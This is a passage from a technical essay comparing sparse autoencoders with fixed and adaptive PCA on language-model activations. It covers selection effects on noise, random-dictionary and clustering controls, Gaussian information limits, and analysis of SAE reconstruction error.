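$$s < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two features' directions. Among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.19, so the condition allows only three active features. It is a worst-case condition, which has to hold even if all the overlaps add up in the same direction. The calculation with random signs is probably closer to ordinary behaviour, but neither shows that a language model's features are arranged this way.

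PCA can't recover features in superposition one by one. It returns only 768 components here, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 features would have no component of their own, and almost none of the rest would have one either. Even if all the features were equally common and strong, the largest eigenvalue would be about nine times the smallest, because random directions crowd together in some parts of the space. The leading components would point towards those parts rather than individual features. Features active on a large share of tokens are the most likely to have their own component, since according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), dense and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share directions.

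### Selection on pure noise

Selecting directions for each token can help even when the data has no sparse features. Suppose the 1,000 coefficients are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This data has no structure, so every orthonormal basis is equally good. A fixed set of 64 coefficients holds, on average, 6.4% of the squared length, or energy.

Now keep the 64 largest coefficients on each token instead. Let $q = 0.064$ be the share kept and $t$ the cutoff that a coefficient's absolute value has to exceed. For a normal distribution, $t = 1.85$. The energy kept per coefficient is

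$$2\int_t^\infty z^2 \varphi(z)\, dz ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Since $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$, integration by parts gives

$$2\int_t^\infty z^2 \varphi(z)\, dz = 2t\varphi(t) + 2\int_t^\infty \varphi(z)\, dz = q + 2t\varphi(t) .$$

The total energy per coefficient is 1, so this is also the fraction kept. With $\varphi(1.85) = 0.072$, it comes to $0.064 + 0.266 = 0.33$. Selection raises the explained variance from 6.4% to 33% even on data with no structure to find.

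*Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) gives a general formula for the energy lost when one keeps only the largest coefficients. The formula shows how much this loss depends on the shape of the distribution. Each row below has 1,000 independent coefficients with equal variance, so a fixed set of 64 always explains 6.4% of the variance and PCA always needs 800 components to explain 80%.

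| Distribution of each coefficient | Variance explained by the 64 largest | Coefficients per token needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Same size on every token, random sign | 6.4% | 800 |
| Normal | 33% | 316 |
| Laplace (double exponential) | 48% | 215 |
| Active on 2% of tokens, same size, random sign | practically 100% | about 16 |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal, with more values near zero and more very large ones. Gribonval and colleagues class it as incompressible because a small share of its coefficients can't capture nearly all the energy, although people often think of it as a model of sparse data. They find that if the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite, any fixed share of the coefficients captures nearly all the energy once the dimension is large enough.

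The gain on noise also shrinks if $k$ stays fixed while the number of directions grows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that the $k$ largest of $n$ normal coefficients hold at most a fraction $\frac{k}{n}(2\ln(2n) + 2)$ of the energy. This bound falls to zero as $n$ increases, though for 64 out of 1,000 it is 110%, which is too loose to be informative. The smallest and largest of the nine models that Delisle and Tan compared with PCA have 511 and 4,095 directions outside PC1. The exact formula gives the 64 largest coefficients 50% of the energy with 511 directions and 12% with 4,095.

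Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the choice of basis matters. Litvak and Tikhomirov (2016), in *Order statistics of vectors with dependent coordinates, and the Karhunen–Loève basis*, studied selection from normally distributed data with unequal variances. (The Karhunen–Loève basis is the PCA basis.) They proved that the PCA error is at most a constant times the error in any other orthonormal basis, whatever the dimension and the number of terms. They do not give the constant, so the theorem can't settle any particular comparison. Still, it suggests that a large improvement over adaptive PCA requires data that is not normal, or a dictionary that is not an orthonormal basis.

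Litvak and Tikhomirov also bound how much selection alone can reduce the error on normally distributed data. For $m$ below half the dimension, a fixed set of $2m$ principal components has at most 20 times the error of the best $m$ chosen per token. No such bound holds for a fixed set of only $m$. If the data has equal variance in $m + 1$ directions and none elsewhere, a fixed set of $m$ omits the same direction for every token, while selection omits only the direction whose coefficient is smallest in magnitude for that token. The ratio of the two errors then grows roughly as $m^2$.

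### Dividing the measured gap

Adaptive PCA applies the same selection to a language model's activations. It uses the ordinary principal components but keeps the ones with the largest coefficients on each token. Continuing the earlier code, three lines give its whole curve:

```
z = (X_test - mu) @ U[:, 1:]              # leaves PC1 out
s = np.sort(z**2, axis=1)[:, ::-1]        # largest first on each token
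fvu_adaptive = 1 - np.cumsum(s.mean(0)) / s.mean(0).sum()
```

Delisle and Tan measured adaptive PCA with 64 coefficients on the same activations as their fixed PCA and SAEs. In GPT-2, FVU outside PC1 is 0.545 with fixed PCA, 0.362 with adaptive PCA, and 0.141 with the SAE. Choosing components per token therefore closes 0.183 of the 0.403 gap between fixed PCA and the SAE, or 45%. The table gives the same breakdown for all nine models, in order of dimension.

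| Model | Dimension | FVU, adaptive PCA | Fall from fixed to adaptive PCA | Further fall to the SAE | Selection's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.211 | 0.124 | 0.096 | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.304 | 0.135 | 0.152 | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.362 | 0.183 | 0.220 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.528 | 0.133 | 0.299 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.426 | 0.097 | 0.219 | 31% |
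| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.435 | 0.087 | 0.225 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.472 | 0.122 | 0.156 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.585 | 0.108 | 0.339 | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.639 | 0.106 | 0.357 | 23% |

Selection lowers FVU by a fairly similar amount in all nine models, between 0.09 and 0.18. It accounts for a smaller share of the gap in the larger models mainly because the SAE's remaining advantage is bigger there. The share is higher in Qwen-2.5-7B than in models of similar size because its standard SAE uses many latents to reconstruct PC1, which both kinds of PCA include without counting it as a component. When the SAE is trained after removing PC1, Qwen's share drops to 32%, in line with those models. In the other eight models, removing PC1 changes the share by about one percentage point or less.

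Applying the earlier power-law estimates to these scores gives the matching ranks. In GPT-2, 64 adaptive components match about 175 fixed ones, and the SAE's 64 latents match about 460. In Pythia-6.9B, the figures are about 170 and 1,390. Recording which 64 of GPT-2's 767 components are in use takes about 313 bits, the same as 39 more coefficients at 8 bits each. The adaptive code is therefore the same size as 103 fixed coefficients, which is still fewer than the roughly 175 it matches.

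How much of this gain would occur on noise? We can apply the formula for normal coefficients to each component separately. If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and all components share one cutoff $c$, then $t_i = c/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and $q_i$ is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds $t_i$ in size. Choosing $c$ so that the $q_i$ add up to 64, the energy kept is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big(q_i + 2 t_i \varphi(t_i)\big) .$$

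With the power-law spectrum fitted to GPT-2, this predicts an FVU of 0.39 for adaptive PCA, and the measured value is 0.36. For Pythia-6.9B, the predicted value is 0.65 and the measured value is 0.64. On these estimates, selection would give 85% to 90% as much improvement on normally distributed noise with the same spectrum as it gives on real activations.

The exact percentages depend on the assumed spectrum, but the agreement in two very different models is good evidence that the coefficients along principal components are not very sparse. Superposition would lead us to expect this, because each component mixes contributions from many features, and sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution. So the success of adaptive PCA is not evidence that the model has sparse features, and any it does have lie along other directions.

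### The rest of the gap

The SAE does even better than adaptive PCA because its dictionary is larger and because training has moved its directions to where they reduce the error most.

Selection with PCA's directions achieves the 45% in GPT-2, and the other 55% depends on selection as well as learned directions. Without selection, learned directions give no advantage, because no fixed set of 64 can beat the first 64 principal components. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and Lan, 2025) describes a family of SAEs that comes close to the case without selection. The method scores all latents over a batch of tokens, forms a pool of the best $K\ell$, and lets the tokens use only latents from the pool, $K$ per token on average. At $\ell = 1$, the whole batch shares $K$ latents, so its reconstructions lie in one $K$-dimensional subspace (apart from the decoder's constant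 offset), and rank-$K$ PCA fitted to that batch would do at least as well. Increasing $\ell$ allows more token-specific choices and favours finer reconstruction. In tests on Pythia-160M, no single value of $\ell$ was best on every measure.

Delisle and Tan's experiments with different widths help separate the effect of dictionary size from that of learning. Adaptive PCA in GPT-2 chooses among 767 components, each with either sign, which effectively gives it 1,534 one-sided directions. The half-width SAE has 1,536 latents. Its FVU is 0.176, compared with 0.362 for adaptive PCA and 0.149 for the standard SAE in the same experiment. So nearly nine-tenths of the standard SAE's remaining advantage over adaptive PCA persists when the dictionaries are about the same size. The comparison is a little rough because the evaluation texts differ, and it covers only GPT-2. In that model, where the directions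 point clearly matters more than how many there are.

A larger dictionary can lower the error without representing any new features. Dalili and Mahdavi study features that occupy a plane or a larger subspace, such as the ring formed by the twelve months in Mistral-7B. Suppose a single feature's values are spread evenly around a circle and a method may use only one direction per token. A fixed component leaves 50% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the better of two perpendicular components on each token leaves 18%. Twelve latents spaced evenly around the circle, with one active at a time, leave 2.3%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Something similar may happen in practice, since Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months in a Mistral-7B SAE.

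With two active latents, two perpendicular directions and their opposites would reconstruct the circle exactly. Splitting is unavoidable only when a feature has more dimensions than there are latents available for it on one token. For a feature of dimension $D$ with $k < D$ latents available, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions needed to bring the error below a distance $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(D-k)/k}$. With $k = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ requires about twice as many directions for a circle and about 16 times as many for a five-dimensional feature.

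This may be one reason why doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE lowered its FVU by only 12%. Training may be another, because only about 4,850 of the wider SAE's 6,144 latents were active often enough for Delisle and Tan to count them as alive.

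## Controls that separate learned features from flexible fitting

In GPT-2, the SAE keeps about 55% of its lead over fixed PCA when PCA can also choose its components for each token. This remaining lead depends on training the directions, but a trained direction can reduce the error without corresponding to anything the language model represents. To find out what training contributes, researchers have replaced parts of the SAE with random numbers or let simpler methods adapt to each token in a similar way.

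### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 500 million tokens of web text. The SAEs have 32 latents per dimension, which makes 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The researchers also trained handicapped versions on the same data:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
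- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The random directions came either from a uniform distribution on the sphere or from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Directions from the normal distribution lean towards the leading principal components. The table gives explained variance at an L0 of 160 for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each token.

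| Version | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.805 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.404 | 0.268 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.562 | 0.424 |

A fixed set of 160 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would explain 3.9% of the variance on average. Choosing 160 per token from 131,072 random directions raises that to 27%, or to 43% if the directions are drawn with the activations' covariance. By the power law estimated earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, the first 160 principal components would explain about 41%. Selecting from a covariance-matched random dictionary therefore explains about as much variance as PCA with the same number of coefficients.

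On the same power law, the two frozen decoders have matching ranks of about 45 and 180, the soft-frozen one about 1,030 and the fully trained SAE about 1,760. These are rough figures, since the power law comes from a slightly different model and different text. (PC1 probably has little influence on them. Where it dominates, as in Delisle and Tan's Llama sample, a trained SAE explains over 99% of the total variance, not 80%.)

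Soft-frozen directions can still learn, because a cosine of 0.8 with their random starts lets them turn by 37°. This weakens what looks like the most damaging result for SAEs, that these near-random directions seem to do nearly as well as trained ones. Each direction can be $0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$, where $r$ is its random start and $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Every latent can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction learned in training, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If ten equally active latents turn this far towards one feature, their parts along the feature add up to 6, while their random parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about 2.5. The sum has a cosine of 0.92 with the feature, and 160 active latents can form many such sums.

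Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a single latent matching the feature, but not a sum of several. They also tried tighter limits on Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. The SAE explains 73.4% of the variance with a minimum cosine of 0.9, and 69.1% with 0.95, which allows a turn of at most 18°. The uniform frozen decoder explains 43.0%, so allowing turns of up to 18° closes about 60% of the gap between it and the fully trained SAE. They suggest that SAEs reduce their error through small adjustments without discovering features. These results also fit the view that the small adjustments contain most of what the SAE has learned.

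The differences are much smaller on tests people use to judge whether latents are meaningful. Sparse probing predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, from one latent, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and scores whether its other facts stay the same.

| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
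|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.486 |

In Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, the soft-frozen version scores slightly higher on editing than the trained one (0.728 against 0.720). Across all the models and SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tabulate, the trained SAE was significantly better than the handicapped version in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with three seeds each. Explained variance therefore best separates trained dictionaries from random ones. We can infer little about a dictionary from a good probing score unless a random dictionary scores clearly worse.

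Controls can also fail. One frozen JumpReLU SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, presumably because its latents never became active. Any SAE would look good compared with a baseline this weak.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares PCA, trained SAEs and a frozen random dictionary on satellite data. With 16 coefficients per vector, PCA explains 70% of the variance in one dataset, the random dictionary 78% and the SAEs about 97%. In another dataset, the figures are 52%, 54% and about 92%. Selecting from a random dictionary does about as well as PCA or somewhat better, and training the dictionary accounts for most of the SAEs' gain over PCA.

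### Clustering

K-means is a much simpler adaptive method. It places a chosen number of centroids to minimise the squared distance from each activation to its nearest centroid, then uses that centroid as the reconstruction. This is like an SAE with one active latent that has a fixed coefficient.

Heimersheim's corrected clustering scores for Pythia-70M, 72–87% of variance explained, come from k-means with about 4,000 and 16,000 centroids at layers 3 and 4. The better SAEs explained over 90%. The interpretability researcher Josh Engels ran the same comparison on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. Clustering explained about 87%, and an SAE with $k = 32$ explained about 95%.

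Clustering looks even stronger when the codes are compared by their size in bits. Identifying one of 3,072 centroids takes 12 bits. An SAE with the same number of latents and $k = 32$ needs about 253 bits to identify the active latents and another 256 to store their coefficients at 8 bits each.

However, PC1 may account for much of this. It holds 82% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's Pythia-70M sample, and a few centroids placed at the massive activations could explain most of that. The ratio of the unexplained shares is a safer guide, because PC1 hardly affects it if both methods reconstruct PC1 well. In GPT-2, clustering leaves 13% of the variance unexplained and the SAE leaves 5%, a ratio of about 2.6.

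Both models are also small. Much of what a small model represents about a token may be the token's identity, which would make its activations unusually easy to cluster. Heimersheim considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and notes that the clustering and SAE scores fall roughly on one line when plotted against L0 on a logarithmic scale.

### Local subspaces

Local PCA fits a separate set of principal components to each cluster, so it keeps some of the within-cluster variation that k-means ignores. Dalili and Mahdavi tested local PCA on GPT-2 small at layer 7, with 120,000 activations from OpenWebText for fitting and 30,000 for testing. With 256 clusters and 16 components per cluster, local PCA explained 84.0% of the held-out variance, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PCA with 256 components.

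Dalili and Mahdavi rebuild each test activation from the subspaces of up to 16 clusters together, so their method can use up to 256 dimensions, the same number as ordinary PCA, not just 16. Recording which 16 of the 256 clusters were chosen takes only about 83 extra bits, equal to about ten coefficients at 8 bits, which is too few to explain the lead over fixed PCA.

The comparison lacks adaptive PCA. Selecting the 256 largest of 767 coefficients for each activation would capture 82% of the energy even in noise with equal variance in every direction. With the power-law spectrum estimated for GPT-2, the formula for normal coefficients gives about 89%, more than local PCA achieves. Adaptive PCA needs more bits to record which coefficients it selected. With the same number of bits as local PCA, it could keep about 190 coefficients and would capture about 83% of the energy. On these estimates,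 local PCA does no better than choosing among global components, so its 84% isn't evidence that activations lie in separate local regions.

(The 74.5% is useful for another reason. It is a held-out point on GPT-2's PCA curve, and the power law fitted at 64 components predicted 72% for it. Salfati's figures for the same number of components implied about 97% outside PC1, so this measurement supports the estimated matching rank of 460.)

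Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a more flexible model of this type to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a mixture of factor analysers, each region $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$ and a matrix $W_j$ of ten directions, and an activation from that region is

$$x = \mu_j + W_j z + \epsilon ,$$

where $z$ holds ten coordinates and $\epsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. Training maximises the probability of the activations, starting from k-means. The largest models have 32,000 regions. If one region clearly fits best, ten coordinates and a 15-bit label describe a token, although the model can also blend regions.

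Shafran and colleagues compare the mixtures with SAEs on editing and steering rather than reconstruction. On a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate and change one property of a subject, the mixtures beat both PCA and large public SAEs. On Gemma, they score 85.7% for the continent a place is in, against 71.7% for SAEs and 70.0% for PCA. The centres alone do just as well on this task. But on multiple-choice questions, where the method has to find the position of the right answer, removing the ten directions lowers the score from 80% to 39%. Both the choice of region and the position within it therefore carry information. Measuring the FVU of these mixtures would allow them to be compared with SAEs and PCA on reconstruction.

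### Gaussian data with the same covariance

Another control changes the data and leaves the method alone. One draws random vectors from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance, then trains an identical SAE on them. With `lam` and `U` from the PCA code, and PC1 left out, this takes three lines:

```
g = rng.standard_normal((N, d - 1))
s = np.sqrt(lam[::-1][1:])             # largest first, without PC1
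X_noise = mu + (g * s) @ U[:, 1:].T
```

Fixed PCA has the same error curve on both datasets, because it depends only on the covariance. If the SAE also reached the same FVU on both, its whole lead over PCA would come from flexible fitting. If it did worse on the noise, the difference would measure how much it gains from structure that the covariance does not describe. No published comparison of SAEs with PCA seems to include this control. (The covariance-matched frozen decoder is a different test, with random directions but real activations.)

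Information theory gives a partial answer without any training. For normally distributed data with variances $\lambda_i$, a code of $R$ bits per token cannot do better than storing every component whose variance exceeds some level $\theta$ with an error of $\theta$, and dropping the rest:

$$R = \sum_{\lambda_i > \theta} \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\min} = \frac{\sum_i \min(\lambda_i, \theta)}{\sum_i \lambda_i} .$$

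The next table applies this limit to the $k = 64$ SAEs of Delisle and Tan, using the fitted power laws and 8 bits per coefficient.

| Model | Bits per token | Lowest possible FVU on Gaussian data | SAE's FVU on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 956 | 0.11 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,048 | 0.30 | 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,112 | 0.39 | 0.247 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,112 | 0.43 | 0.282 |

In the three larger models, the SAE does better on real activations than any code of that size could do on Gaussian data. These models' activations must therefore have structure beyond their covariance, and flexible fitting can't be the whole explanation. This conclusion depends on the assumed power-law spectra, but they predicted adaptive PCA's score to within 0.03 in both models where we checked. For GPT-2, the comparison is inconclusive. An SAE is far from an ideal code, so training one on Gaussian data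 might well show a difference there too.

The limit casts more doubt on the clustering results. With 16,384 centroids, or 14 bits, no method could explain more than about 36% of the variance outside PC1 in Gaussian data with Pythia-70M's estimated spectrum. If PC1 is included and holds 82% of the variance, the limit rises to about 87%, the top of Heimersheim's range. The published clustering scores could therefore occur on data with no clusters, and someone would have to recompute them outside PC1 to find out. Heimersheim mentioned a tentative 70–85% for random data, but had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the figure. The random data in such a test needs the same covariance as the real activations, because on noise with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, 16,384 centroids could explain at most 4%, which real activations would easily exceed.

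### Sparse features or local regions

If activations have structure beyond their covariance, they may be sums of sparse features, each of which can occur with many others, as many researchers who train SAEs assume. They may instead lie in many local regions with few dimensions each, which any method that adapts to the token can exploit. An SAE would reconstruct well in either case.

The two accounts differ in how freely the parts combine. Suppose a token has three independent attributes with ten possible values each. A sum of features needs 30 directions, three of them active at a time. Clustering needs 1,000 centroids, one for each combination, and a fourth such attribute raises that to 10,000. If attributes combine freely, clustering should fit worse relative to a sum of features as models represent more about each token, but the gap should not grow if the choice of region determines nearly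 all the attributes.

Some of the evidence supports regions. Shafran and colleagues find many regions that each cover a single word, such as "in", in varying contexts. When Dalili and Mahdavi ran PCA on GPT-2 activations for prompts about times and dates, 14 components explained 90% of the variance, far fewer than general text requires. However, controlled prompts vary less than natural text, so the number would be low in any case. In the satellite data, the leading SAE latents are effectively pieces of the leading principal components, each covering one part of the world.

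Other results favour separate features that add up. In GPT-2, allowing 32 latents per token rather than one centroid cut the unexplained variance by more than half. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained an SAE whose latents switch on together in groups of six, so each group can represent a small subspace. With the same number of directions and the same L0 of 120, it recovered 98.7% of GPT-2's loss, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.6%. The grouped SAE therefore left about three times as much loss unrecovered, although it was better at keeping related concepts, such as the days of the week, together.

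A mixture of the two seems likely. A region could reflect the current word, with features for topic, grammar or language added to it. Counting which sets of latents occur together could test this. A few active latents should almost determine the rest if latents only mark regions, but the rest would be much harder to predict if latents combine freely.

Even where sparse features exist, good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. With realistic differences in how often features occur, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

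Those percentages give equal weight to a feature that occurs in 6% of samples and one that occurs once in 300,000. Given the distribution of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so the SAEs miss less than the percentages suggest. Features also interfere with each other heavily in this test. By the earlier formula for overlapping directions, interference from 20 active features has a standard deviation of 0.45 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.16 in GPT-2's 768.

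But the result from a second version, where all features are equally common, is hard to dismiss. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

An SAE with too few active latents can have a lower error because its directions are wrong. For example, a dataset might have two perpendicular features, $a$ and $b$, both of strength 1. Half of the tokens contain both, a quarter contain only $a$ and a quarter only $b$. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. If the latents point along $a$ and $b$, the SAE drops a feature on half of the tokens, and its mean squared error is 0.5. If each latent is rotated 32° towards the other, the error on tokens with both features falls from 1 to 0.11, and the error on the others rises from 0 to 0.28.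 The mean falls to 0.19, although neither latent matches a feature any more. With two active latents per token ($k = 2$), the correct directions would give no error.

A third latent along $a + b$ would remove the error even at $k = 1$. The dictionary would then have one latent for each combination, as in clustering. At a very low L0, an SAE may therefore look like a clustering method even if the data is a sum of features.

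Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this mixing in trained SAEs. They built synthetic data from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at a time and random correlations between them. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features into every latent. The mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from the correct directions when trained with an L0 of 1.8.

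A plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore make the mixed dictionary look better than the correct one. The matching rank would too, because mixing lowers FVU at a given L0, and PCA then needs more components to match the SAE's reconstruction even though the SAE's latents are worse.

An L0 that is too high can also produce mixed latents, as an L0 of 18 did in the 50-feature experiment, though many latents remained correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to check L0 without knowing the true features. They compute the dot product of each centred activation in a batch of $b$ with every dictionary direction, sort all the values and take the $nb$-th largest, with $n$ well above any plausible L0. If each latent represents one feature, most latents should have little overlap with a random activation, and this value should be small. On the synthetic data, it is lowest at the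 true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 indicated by this check also gives the best sparse probing results, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

For a comparison with PCA, it makes sense to report this value beside the matching rank for every SAE on the frontier. If an SAE has a high matching rank but an L0 well below the one this check indicates, part of its lead may come from mixed features.

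## What both methods leave unexplained

With 64 coefficients per token besides PC1, PCA leaves between a third and three quarters of the variance outside PC1 unexplained in the nine models, and standard SAEs leave between an eighth and a third. The unexplained variance has a very different structure in each method, and improving either method requires knowing what it leaves out.

### Two kinds of residual

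For every token, the residual, or error, of rank-$r$ PCA lies in the $d - r$ dimensions of the dropped components, at right angles to the reconstruction (measured from the mean). The residual is zero when $r = d$.

An SAE's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, can point in any direction, and the direction changes from token to token because the active latents change. The error need not be orthogonal to the reconstruction on any particular token. But if training has found the best decoder, moving a latent's direction $d_j$ slightly cannot lower the mean squared error. The derivative with respect to $d_j$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[z_j e]$, so $\mathbb{E}[z_j e] = 0$ for every latent. Across tokens, the error is therefore uncorrelated with every coefficient $z_j$, and so with the reconstruction.

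Nothing guarantees that the error of a trained SAE vanishes as the dictionary grows. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 includes a term that does not depend on width, $e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$, with $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. At $k = 64$ the law gives these values:

| Latents | Term that shrinks with width | Constant term | Total normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
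| 131,072 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.37 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.074 | 0.188 | 0.26 |

With 16 million latents, the constant term is already more than 70% of the error. Allowing more active latents barely lowers it, since doubling $k$ reduces it by only 6%. (The law holds only for $k$ far below $d$.)

Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. The extreme case would be unstructured noise, which adding latents would hardly help an SAE reconstruct. The term describes the widths they tested and can't stay constant at every width, since an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct anything.

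### How much of the error is a linear function of the activation

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, is the most detailed study of this residual. It covers 329 released SAEs: the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They dropped the first 200 positions of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which also removed any massive activations at the first token. About 247,000 activations remained. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

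One regression predicts the squared length of the error, $\|e\|^2$, from the activation. It explains 70–95% of the variance, except in the first and last few layers, where it does worse. The token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's norm and the language model's loss on the token are all much worse predictors, though token identity does better in the first few layers.

A second regression predicts the error vector itself, using a full $d \times d$ matrix $B$ and a constant. It explains between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE, and less for SAEs that are wider or have a higher L0. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, $Bx$, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. If the regression has a given $R^2$ (the fraction of the error's variance that it explains), then adding $Bx$ to the SAE's reconstruction leaves

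$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \text{FVU} \times (1 - R^2).$$

(They average $R^2$ over coordinates, so the equation is only approximate for their figures.)

In the middle layers, this nonlinear FVU is about the same at every width if L0 is held fixed, while the linear part shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The pattern also holds for individual tokens. In some other layers the nonlinear part also falls with width, but Gemma Scope has few SAEs for measuring it there. When the researchers extrapolate to very wide SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, total FVU levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain.

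The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also differ in other ways. The researchers took an SAE whose error was split about equally between the two and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while the one trained on the linear error left 54%. The latents of the SAE trained on the linear error were also about five percentage points easier for a language model to explain. Both differences favor the linear error, but they are small.

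### What linear predictability shows

Even if half of an SAE's error is linearly predictable, a few principal components won't necessarily fix half of it, because the matrix $B$ uses all $d$ coordinates of the activation and its output can vary in all $d$ directions. Suppose an SAE picks the right latents but sets every coefficient 20% too low. Its error is $0.2x$, which is perfectly predictable, but in a space of 1,000 dimensions with equal variance, 64 principal components would capture only 6.4% of it. PCA's own residual is also 100% linearly predictable, at every rank.

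A high $R^2$ is also less surprising than it looks, because the error is part of the activation that predicts it. Take a single coordinate with mean zero, and write $x = \hat{x} + e$ with $e$ uncorrelated with $\hat{x}$, as in a well-trained SAE. Then $\mathbb{E}[xe] = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$, and

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xe]^2}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \text{FVU}.$$

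With many coordinates, $R^2$ is at least the FVU, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So if an SAE has an FVU of 0.25, at least 25% of its error is linearly predictable, whatever the cause.

The minimum can be far below the actual value even when there are no features to miss. For Gaussian data with the power-law spectrum estimated for Gemma-2-9B, an ideal code with an FVU of 0.21 drops the weakest components and stores the others with some error. About 67% of its error would be linearly predictable. So when Engels and colleagues report that about half of the error in real SAEs is linearly predictable, that is not by itself evidence of unlearned features. Better evidence is that the linear part shrinks as SAEs get wider.

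"Nonlinear" error can come from missing features that are ordinary directions. Suppose the features overlap so heavily that the learned and missing ones occupy the same dimensions in the same proportions. If missing features account for a fraction $f$ of the variance, then $R^2 = f$ and the nonlinear FVU is $f(1-f)$. With half of the variance missing, a quarter of the total variance would look nonlinear.

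This probably explains why a control did not work as the researchers had hoped. They made synthetic activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and deleted some of the directions to imitate an SAE that had not learned them. The regression should have left no nonlinear error, but it left some, and the amount followed a parabola, as $f(1-f)$ does, when they deleted more directions.

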